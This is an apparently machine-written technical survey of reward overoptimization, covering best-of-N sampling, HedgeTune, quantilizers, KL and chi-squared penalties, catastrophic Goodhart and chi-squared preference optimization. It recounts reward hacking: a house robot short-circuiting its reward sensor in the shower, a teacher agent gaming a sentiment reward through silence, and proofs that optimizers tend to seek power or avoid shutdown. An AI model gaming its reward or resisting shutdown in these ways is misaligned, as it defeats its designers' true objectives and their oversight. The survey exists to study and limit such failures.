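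The two ratios also coincide for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, if the comparison policy gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy does. That may explain why best-of-N did fairly well in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used mathematics and chemistry questions. The experiments drew 8,192 answers per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On grade-school mathematics, the weakest of the four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the largest raised it by 13.1%. On harder mathematics problems, all four raised it. So drawing thousands of samples can be safe or harmful depending on how good the reward model is.

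Whether best-of-N is optimal also depends on how proxy error and policy performance are measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every proxy score by 10 would change the mean squared error but not the answer that best-of-N selects. They instead measure a proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true objective about which of two reference answers is better. They judge a policy by its win rate, which is how often its answers beat the reference policy's, with ties counting as half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal.

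This is consistent with the earlier result, because a low rate of disagreement can't guarantee a high average true value. Stopping is still necessary. In the running example, the proxy gets only 2% of comparisons wrong, but the win rate peaks at 78% for N = 11 and is below 50% from N = 65. Sriraman and Block propose a modified version of best-of-N whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

### When there is only one peak

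Finding the best N is much easier if the true average rises to a single peak and then falls. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues from the previous section is too broad because its proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The theorem holds if the true value has a single peak as you move up the proxy's ranking.

To see why, let *u* be an answer's position when the reference policy's answers are ranked by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Best-of-N picks position *u* with density N*u*^(N−1), which concentrates near the top as N grows. If the true value has a single peak as *u* increases, it crosses any level *c* at most twice, once while rising and once while falling.

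Averages of this type have a *variation-diminishing property*, described in *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms* (2024), which means that averaging can't create additional crossings. If two crossings remain, they come in the same order. So as N grows, the true average can go from below *c* to above it and back, but it can't fall below *c* and then rise above it again. Since this holds for every level *c*, the true average has at most one peak. According to *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025), mathematicians had already extended the property to single-peaked functions under a condition called total positivity, which the best-of-N density satisfies.

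A designer usually can't verify that the true value has a single peak without trusted labels from all parts of the ranking.

### Solving for the peak

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak from a set of answers that have both a proxy score and a trusted score. It first converts the proxy scores into positions *u*. It then looks for the N where a small increase would leave the true average unchanged, which means solving

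average of [true value × (1 + N ln *u*) × *u*^(N−1)] = 0

where the average is over the reference policy's answers. The factor 1 + N ln *u* is positive only near the top of the ranking, above *u* = e^(−1/N). Those are the answers that best-of-N would return more often if N were slightly larger. At the solution, what the policy gains from returning them more often exactly offsets what it loses from returning the others less often. In the running example the solution is N ≈ 13.8, which rounds to the correct answer of 14.

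The designer has to collect the trusted scores only once, either from people or from a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every answer.

HedgeTune can also set the parameters of two variants of best-of-N. *Soft best-of-N* picks randomly among the N answers, favoring those with higher proxy scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favors them, from not at all (which reproduces the reference policy) to completely (which is ordinary best-of-N). The designer can therefore draw many samples and still optimize the proxy only weakly.

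*Best-of-Poisson*, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, is best-of-N with N set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It closely imitates the policy with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence. When the two have the same average proxy score, measured as a position in the ranking, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. Developers can therefore use it to preview the effects of different KL penalties without training a new model for each one. It has no particular advantage at the peak. In the running example, its best true average is 0.631, with about 14 samples on average, compared with 0.636 for a fixed N.

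### How well the tuning works

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a deliberately corrupted proxy. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, scored them with a reward model, and treated those scores as the true values. The proxy matched the true values except near the top, where they reversed it so that better summaries got lower scores. As N grew, the true value rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% once N reached roughly 50.

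They then trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger "gold" reward model, sometimes adding noise to a quarter of the labels. For each of 800 prompts, they had 12,600 answers from a Pythia model. Overoptimization was more visible with noisy labels and with less training data. Where the gold score had a peak, tuning N reached it. Soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the same peak, and its score then stayed nearly level as N increased. With some of the small reward models, the gold score fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all.

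In a few cases the gold score fell or stayed level at first and rose only at large N. HedgeTune could then pick the worst N instead of the best, because its equation also holds at the bottom of a dip, where the true average is momentarily flat. A designer can guard against this by estimating the true average at several values of N on either side of the solution.

Both experiments had a gold score for every answer, so neither shows how HedgeTune performs with a small set of trusted scores. In the running example, the outcome depends on whether that set includes an exploit. Suppose the designer labels 100 answers and finds two exploits, when the expected number is one. HedgeTune would then choose N = 8, and the true average would be 0.619, only slightly below the best possible. But there is a 37% chance that the 100 answers include no exploit. The proxy would then match the trusted scores perfectly,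 the equation would have no solution, and the designer would conclude that more samples are always better.

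## Quantilization: sampling from the top fraction of trusted behaviour

To stop early at the right point, a designer needs to know when the true objective starts to fall, and a small set of labels can fail to show this. Quantilization requires less information. It caps how much more often the new policy can give any one answer than the reference policy does, which limits the damage from the proxy's errors wherever they are.

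Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilization in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *q-quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's possible answers by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples one of them in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. When q = 1, it is the reference policy. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches full optimization over the answers that the reference policy can produce.

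MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. One objection to satisficing is that an agent could reach its target by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do that if the people or programs whose behaviour forms its reference distribution would almost never do it.

### The guarantee

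Suppose each answer's true value is its proxy score minus a hidden harm, which is never negative and averages *k* over the reference policy's answers. The proof has three steps.

1. The answers that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the reference policy. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q. So no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
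2. Hidden costs are never negative, so each answer's contribution to the average cost grows by a factor of at most 1/q.
3. Adding up the contributions, the average hidden cost is at most *k*/q.

The quantilizer's true average is therefore at least its average proxy score minus *k*/q. In the running example, only the exploit has a hidden cost, so *k* = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed true average | Actual true average |
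|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 0.11 | 0.818 | 0.09 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 0.05 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the proxy's only error is on its top-ranked answer, which every quantilizer in the table makes exactly 1/q times as likely. If some of the proxy's error were on lower-ranked answers, the actual average could be higher than the guarantee. At q = 0.11, the quantilizer's true average is also higher than 0.636, the best that best-of-N can reach.

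### Choosing q

A designer who knows *k* can find the q with the highest guarantee without seeing any true values. The designer starts at the top of the ranking and adds answers as long as the next one's proxy score is higher than the current guarantee. In the example, the good answers score 0.8, which stays above the guarantee as the designer adds them. The fair answers score 0.5, which is below the guarantee of 0.727 at that point, so the designer stops at q = 0.11.

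The estimate of *k* can be fairly inaccurate without changing the choice of q. Any estimate between 0.002 and 0.035 leads to q = 0.11. Estimates between 0.035 and 0.185 lead to q = 0.5, which falls short of the best result but still gives 0.55. Underestimating *k* is much more dangerous. If the designer estimates *k* below 0.002, the procedure stops at q = 0.01 or lower, and the policy always gives the exploit.

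Sometimes the designer knows only the proxy's mean squared error. A quantilizer's coverage is at most 1/q, so by the basic inequality its average error is at most √(mean squared error / q). With a mean squared error of 0.01, the best choice is again q = 0.11. The guarantee drops to 0.52 because the same mean squared error could come from a worse pattern of mistakes.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

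Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a worst-case sense. For any policy, an adversary choosing hidden costs that must average *k* over the reference policy's answers will put all of the cost on the answer with the highest density ratio. The policy's average hidden cost is then *k* times that ratio, so the designer has to cap the density ratio to limit the worst case.

The q-quantilizer is the policy with the highest proxy score under a cap of 1/q. It gives each answer as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the top-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1. So for any other policy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good.

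A policy has no guarantee if it gives an answer that the reference policy never gives, because the adversary can make that answer as costly as it likes without changing *k*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this problem affects many ways of combining imitation with optimization. If an algorithm adds a bonus for resembling the demonstrations and then picks the single action with the highest total, its density ratio on that action can be very large, and is infinite when actions vary continuously.

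The best guarantee doesn't always come with the best result. "Always good" has a density ratio of 10, so it guarantees 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while the quantilizer with the same cap, q = 0.1, guarantees 0.72. But "always good" actually earns 0.8, and the quantilizer earns only 0.72 because it chooses the exploit 10% of the time. A designer who had reason to think that the top scores were mostly errors could skip the top 1% and sample from the next 10%, but that reason would have to come from something other than the proxy scores or *k*.

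### When the proxy can also be too low

The proof assumes that the proxy never underrates an answer. Carey drops this assumption in a framework called the *robust reward problem*. The designer supplies a proxy and some human demonstrations. The true objective is the proxy plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and the designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −*k* over the demonstrations. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will show them in practice. The agent should choose the policy that does best on the true objective in the worst case.

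Carey finds that the right policy depends on how large the hidden reward can be:

- **It has an upper limit *c*.** A quantilizer is still optimal, but its guarantee falls by a further *c*(1 − q)/q.
- **It has a lower limit but no upper limit.** The best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation. Any other policy has a worst case no better than a mixture of those two.
- **It has no limits.** Only imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators and some other action less often. An adversary can attach a huge loss to the first and balance it with a huge gain on the second, so that the average over the demonstrations doesn't change.

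This kind of balancing can do harm even when the hidden rewards are small. In the running example, suppose that the good answer and the exploit are both worth 0, while every poor answer is worth 0.36 instead of 0.2. Over the reference policy's answers, the losses average 0.09 and the gains 0.08, so the net loss is still 0.01. But the 0.11-quantilizer now earns 0 instead of the promised 0.727.

A designer can avoid this problem by measuring *k* as the average *overestimate*, with every underestimate counted as zero. Underestimates on some answers then can't cancel overestimates on others, and the *k*/q bound holds however much the proxy underrates any answer. The bound from the mean squared error has the same advantage. Carey's negative results therefore apply to designers who know only the net error, which they would learn by comparing the average proxy score with the average true value.

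### Carey's experiments

Carey built three simulated tasks in which the proxy differs from the true objective.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

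For each task, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers got high proxy scores and low true scores in all three tasks. In Mountain Car, for example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, while those with larger q were about the same as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

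This is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden reward has an upper limit, and so the only one where the quantilizer has a guarantee. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a limited number of examples. The top 1% of demonstrations is about 38 examples in Hopper and about 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the proxy score didn't rise consistently as q fell, so those networks probably weren't reproducing the best demonstrations. The results are better evidence about how hard it is to train a quantilizer than about the rule itself.

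### Best-of-N and practical quantilizers

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. With continuous scores, its density ratio at position *u* in the proxy ranking is the N*u*^(N−1) from the previous section, which is at most N. So the average hidden cost of best-of-N is at most N × *k*. *BOND* (2024), which trains language models to imitate best-of-N, derives the exact probabilities for discrete answers with no tied scores, where the ratio is also at most N.

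In the running example, best-of-14 has an average proxy score of 0.768 and a hidden cost of at most 0.14, so its true average is guaranteed to be at least 0.628. It is actually 0.636. A quantilizer with the same cap, q = 1/14, has a proxy average of 0.828 and a true average of 0.688. It does better because it gives every answer it keeps as much probability as the cap allows. Best-of-N reaches the cap only at the very top of the ranking and puts the rest of its probability on lower-ranked answers.

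Sriraman and Block use a related idea in their modified version of best-of-N. They penalize a policy for the total probability by which it exceeds *M* times the reference policy's probabilities. Among policies with no such excess, a quantilizer with q = 1/*M* has the highest win rate under the proxy.

A designer can approximate a quantilizer with a language model by drawing *n* answers, ranking them, and picking one at random from the top *m*. The cap is then exactly *n*/*m*, even for small samples, because each of the *n* draws has at most a 1/*m* chance of being returned. Best-of-N is the case where *m* = 1. In the running example, picking at random from the top 11 of 100 answers gives a true average of about 0.69, slightly below the ideal 0.727, because some batches have too few good answers to fill the top 11 and fair ones take the remaining places.

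The designer can also check how far a selection rule has moved from the reference policy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the best-of-N density ratio of an answer by drawing samples from the reference model and counting how many score lower. This requires no other model, but the estimate is biased when the number of samples is limited.

Sampling becomes impractical when q is tiny. A one-in-a-million quantilizer needs at least a million draws for each answer. The designer would instead have to train a model or run a search that finds such answers directly, and it is hard to ensure that the result respects the cap. In a discussion of risk-averse AI on Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in December 2024, describes quantilizers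 as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for moderate values of q, where sampling works well.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

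Suppose that at most *m* of the *n* states are corrupt, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold. In the worst case, all *m* corrupt states pass it and are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − *m* / ((1 − δ)*n*))

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer uncorrupted states to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*m*/*n*), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(*m*/*n*))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1 per step.

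How well randomizing protects an agent depends on what it randomizes over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomizes over high-scoring actions will almost always end up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states will end up there half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because they may all collect their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general method therefore ensures that the candidate policies draw their rewards from separate sets of states. They say the method is impractical because it has to evaluate every policy that uses a fixed rule for each state.

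They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had a true reward of 0.1. With four goal tiles, a standard Q-learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With one goal tile, the quantilizing agents earned only 0.05 to 0.38, and even an ideal quantilizer would have earned only about 0.45, since half of its draws would land on the corrupt tile.

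Results also vary widely around these averages. Each agent picks a tile once and stays there, so a run usually goes very well or very badly. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.32 and 0.39. For a designer who can't tolerate a single bad run, the probability of a corrupt choice matters as well as the average.

### Sequences of actions

Density ratios multiply over a sequence of actions. If an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately with q = 0.11, each step can become about 9 times as likely, and some five-step sequences about 62,000 times as likely. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the limit on hidden harm is about 62,000 × *k*.

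In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its reference policy is a coin flip. Another computer happens to record each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the reference policy, but together the trades could encode a dangerous AI system, which a million coin flips would essentially never produce.

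Quantilizing whole sequences restores the cap of 1/q, but leaves much less room for optimization. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and is scored on their sum, and the reference policy picks both at random. Quantilizing each number separately with q = 1/8 gives an average total of 1.875, but can make a pair up to 64 times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing the pair as a whole with the same q keeps the cap at 8, but lowers the average total to 1.67.

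Quantilizing each step separately is safe when the steps' harms add up and don't depend on one another, as with a series of independent questions. The total hidden harm is then at most 1/q times what the reference policy would cause over the same number of steps. When actions affect which states come next, the relevant ratio is between the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and the reference policy. If the hidden harm is a discounted sum of penalties for the states visited, the best worst-case policy maximizes average proxy reward minus *k* times its highest occupancy ratio. For a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a computer can find this policy efficiently. The policy no longer amounts to sampling from a top fraction, because the agent can't always reach the states such sampling would select.

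### A reference policy that already does harm

The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it is weak if the reference policy sometimes causes disasters. Suppose the exploit in the running example is worth −20 instead of 0. The reference policy's true average drops to 0.175, *k* rises to 0.21, and the 0.11-quantilizer averages −1.09. A designer who knew the new *k* would find that q = 1 has the best guarantee, so they wouldn't optimize at all.

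According to MIRI, Taylor identified a related problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. These might cancel out under the reference policy, making it look harmless on average. But a quantilizer can multiply the harms by up to 1/q without keeping the benefits that balanced them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect some reference policies to be safe. It identifies conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is harmless. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as an intermediate q does in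 the running example. But random behaviour is safe in this argument because it is incompetent, so the argument doesn't extend to a reference policy that is itself a highly capable model.

Randomness alone doesn't make a quantilizer cautious. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for most objectives, many kinds of decision-maker tend to choose actions that keep more outcomes available, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Its results cover quantilizers that sample from a uniform distribution over outcomes. To avoid this tendency, a quantilizer needs a reference policy that rarely takes such actions.

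### Harm that depends on frequency

The proof assumes that an action's hidden harm is fixed, but some actions become more harmful as they become more common. Prescribing a last-resort antibiotic occasionally does little damage, but a system that prescribes it routinely could breed resistant bacteria. If the harm per prescription is proportional to how often the system prescribes the drug, prescribing it 9 times as often causes about 81 times as much total harm. A trading strategy that is harmless when one investor uses it could cause a crash if thousands of copies of a program use it at the same time.

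For harms like these, the designer has to extend the guarantee from single actions to the whole deployment. One way is to treat all of the system's decisions as a single action and quantilize over these combined actions. That requires a trusted distribution over entire deployments, and there are usually far too few past deployments to provide one. Otherwise the designer needs a separate limit on how often the system may take each action, based on knowledge of how the harm grows.

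## Penalizing distance from the reference policy

A quantilizer caps every density ratio at the same level. Developers who train language models usually put a price on distance instead. They look for the policy that maximizes

average proxy score − β × divergence from the reference policy

A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and β = 0 optimizes the proxy fully. Maximizing the proxy under a fixed limit on the divergence is equivalent, because each limit corresponds to some β. The choice of divergence matters much more than the choice between a penalty and a limit, since KL and chi-squared penalties produce very different policies from the same proxy.

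### How each penalty reweights answers

At the best policy, the designer can't gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. So for every answer with any probability, the proxy score minus the cost of adding slightly more probability must come to the same number. If *w* is the answer's density ratio, that cost is β ln *w* under a KL penalty and β*w* under a chi-squared penalty, plus a constant in each case. Solving for *w* gives:

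- KL: *w* = exp(score / β), divided by a constant
- chi-squared: *w* = (score − λ) / β, or zero if the score is below λ

The constant and the cutoff λ make the probabilities add up to 1. (The chi-squared formula uses half the chi-squared divergence as the penalty, following Huang and colleagues. With the full divergence, every β below would be half as large.)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the KL solution as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(score / β) in place of the likelihood. The only evidence in this update is the proxy score, so a high enough score can outweigh a low prior. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an answer can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy with a KL penalty (e^(1/β)), but at most 11 times as likely with a chi-squared penalty (1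 + 1/β).

### The two penalties in the running example

The best KL penalty, with β near 0.17, gives a true average of about 0.54. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.032 gives 0.68. Both policies return the exploit about 15% of the time, so the difference comes from the other answers.

| Density ratio of each answer | Poor | Fair | Good | Exploit | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 0.54 |
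| Chi-squared, β = 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 0.68 |

Under a KL penalty, the gap between two answers' scores determines how much one gains on the other. The good answer scores 0.3 more than the fair one and gains on it by a factor of e^(0.3/β), while the exploit scores 0.2 more than the good answer and gains on it by e^(0.2/β). Lowering β to remove the fair answers therefore also increases the exploit's advantage. At β = 0.1, the policy returns the exploit 38% of the time and the true average drops to 0.46. The chi-squared penalty removes the poor and fair answers completely while making the exploit's density ratio only 1.7 times the good answer's.

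The chi-squared penalty also leaves more room for error in choosing β. Any value from about 0.008 to 0.22 beats the best KL result. Choosing 0.032 didn't require knowing the true value of any individual answer. It is the proxy's root mean squared error, 0.1, divided by the square root of 10, the coverage of "always good".

The basic inequality bounds the chi-squared policy's average error by √(9.4 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31. Its proxy average is 0.83, so its true average is at least 0.52. A designer who knows only the mean squared error can't do noticeably better, because chi-squared divergence measures coverage, the quantity that appears in the inequality.

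The KL result depends heavily on how far the top scores are above the rest. If the designer replaces each score with its rank under the proxy, breaking ties at random, the exploit scores barely higher than the good answers, and the best KL penalty gives 0.63.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a family of penalties, based on the Rényi divergences, that connects these rules. The penalty of order α, where α is above 1, gives density ratios proportional to (score − cutoff) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). This is the chi-squared rule at α = 2, and it becomes the KL rule as α approaches 1. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes a quantilizer, which gives every answer above the cutoff the same density ratio. In the running example, the quantilizer is still the best of the three, at 0.727, because it doesn't favor the exploit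 over the good answers.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely when very large errors in the proxy are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxy scores that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

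Their construction makes extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the proxy's errors follow the power law used earlier, so the chance of exceeding *x* is *x* to the power −2.5. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average error by about 17, at a KL divergence of only 0.0002. Raising the probability of an error above a trillion to 10⁻¹¹ also adds about 17, at a KL divergence below a billionth. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0002 could raise the average error by at most 0.02.

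Such a policy changes so few answers that the average true value barely moves, unless true values are also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a huge improvement in the proxy with almost no gain in true value.

A chi-squared penalty would block this example's policy, whose coverage is about 100,000. Limiting coverage limits the average error, by the basic inequality, whenever the mean squared error is finite, as it is for this power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* proves a similar bound for the whole Rényi family and a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential.

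The KL penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The weight exp(score / β) splits into one factor for the true value and one for the error, so the penalty favors high true values exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β shrinks. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but the result requires tails lighter than exponential, because with exponential errors the penalized objective has no maximum once β is too small.

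To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal, but an outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

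Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama, yet its average score would rise by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger optimizer might find a worse exploit.

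If reward models have light tails, heavy tails don't explain why the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. The errors also do so in the running example, where the KL penalty does poorly even though every score is between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

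A designer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the proxy score. This is harmless when extreme scores are meaningless, but capping a trading program's rewards would remove its incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

A designer may trust people's behavior but have only a model that imitates it. Training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do, but not that it avoids everything people would never do. If a person never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

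In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that this gap gives a capable optimizer a lot of freedom. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable theory of the person's behavior and gives simpler theories more weight. For any theory that fits the data, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will start maximizing the proxy. The data can't count against this second theory, so the imitator must give it some weight.

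An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second theory predicts. The KL penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the proxy and one further number, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. Their agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the KL penalty. The researchers set a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation instead of a fixed penalty weight.

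With a budget of 20, the teacher agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start to switch to silence. Staying silent then used little of the budget, because Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the budget-10 agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the budget-20 agent's in 89%.

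A KL limit of 10 lets a policy make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent's behavior had probably diverged further from people's than from Mixtral's. Since most of the divergence occurs at the start, they advise developers to limit the total KL divergence of a conversation rather than the average per token, which falls as the conversation gets longer.

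*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a more cautious imitator that could serve as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory of the person's behavior that remains plausible. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator also limits its KL divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

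### Chi-squared preference optimization

Developers can add a chi-squared penalty to language-model training with a small change to DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the KL formula to give each answer's score. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, that score equals β ln *w* plus a constant, so developers can fit the density ratios *w* directly to people's preferences.

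In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues introduce χPO, which replaces ln *w* with *w* + ln *w*, where *w* is an answer's density ratio. The added *w* term supplies a chi-squared penalty. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can cut an answer's probability to zero, which makes it impossible to work out the answer's score from *w*. The method also clips extreme differences between answers' scores.

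With *n* comparisons and a suitable β, χPO's regret relative to a comparison policy shrinks in proportion to √(coverage / *n*), where coverage is measured for that policy. This requires the policies under consideration to include the best one under the combined penalty. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because of the standard model that turns rewards into preferences. If people's preferences don't follow any score, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers the best policy.

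In their example, half of the reference policy's output is a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2*n*). There is about a 14% chance that the data contains neither rare answer, in which case their learned scores may be swapped. If they are, and *n* = 10,000 and β = 0.05, a policy optimized with a KL penalty gives the worthless answer 69% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a chi-squared penalty with the same β.

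A KL penalty can still work well in this simple case if the designer chooses β carefully. At β = 1/ln *n*, or about 0.11, the resulting policy gives the safe answer 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that DPO can fail for every choice of β.

They compared the methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline.

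| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, in the top row, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. χPO does much less damage than DPO when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long, though its win rate still fell by more than 8 points between the first two rows.

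### InferenceTimePessimism

A designer can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training anything. InferenceTimePessimism, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, works on one question at a time:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of (score − λ) / β over the N answers, counting negative values as zero, equals 1.
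3. Go through a list of N draws and accept each one with a probability proportional to its (score − λ) / β, scaled so that the highest possible score would always be accepted. Return the first accepted answer, or one extra draw if there is none.

In the running example with β = 0.032, the cutoff is about 0.53. The algorithm always accepts an exploit, accepts a good answer 58% of the time, and rejects everything else. It returns an answer after about 15 draws on average.

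As before, *C* is the comparison policy's coverage and ε is the proxy's root mean squared error. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most, leaving out constants,

ε√*C* + β*C* + ε²/β

The first part is the proxy's error on the comparison policy. The second is what the designer loses because the penalty discourages moving toward that policy.

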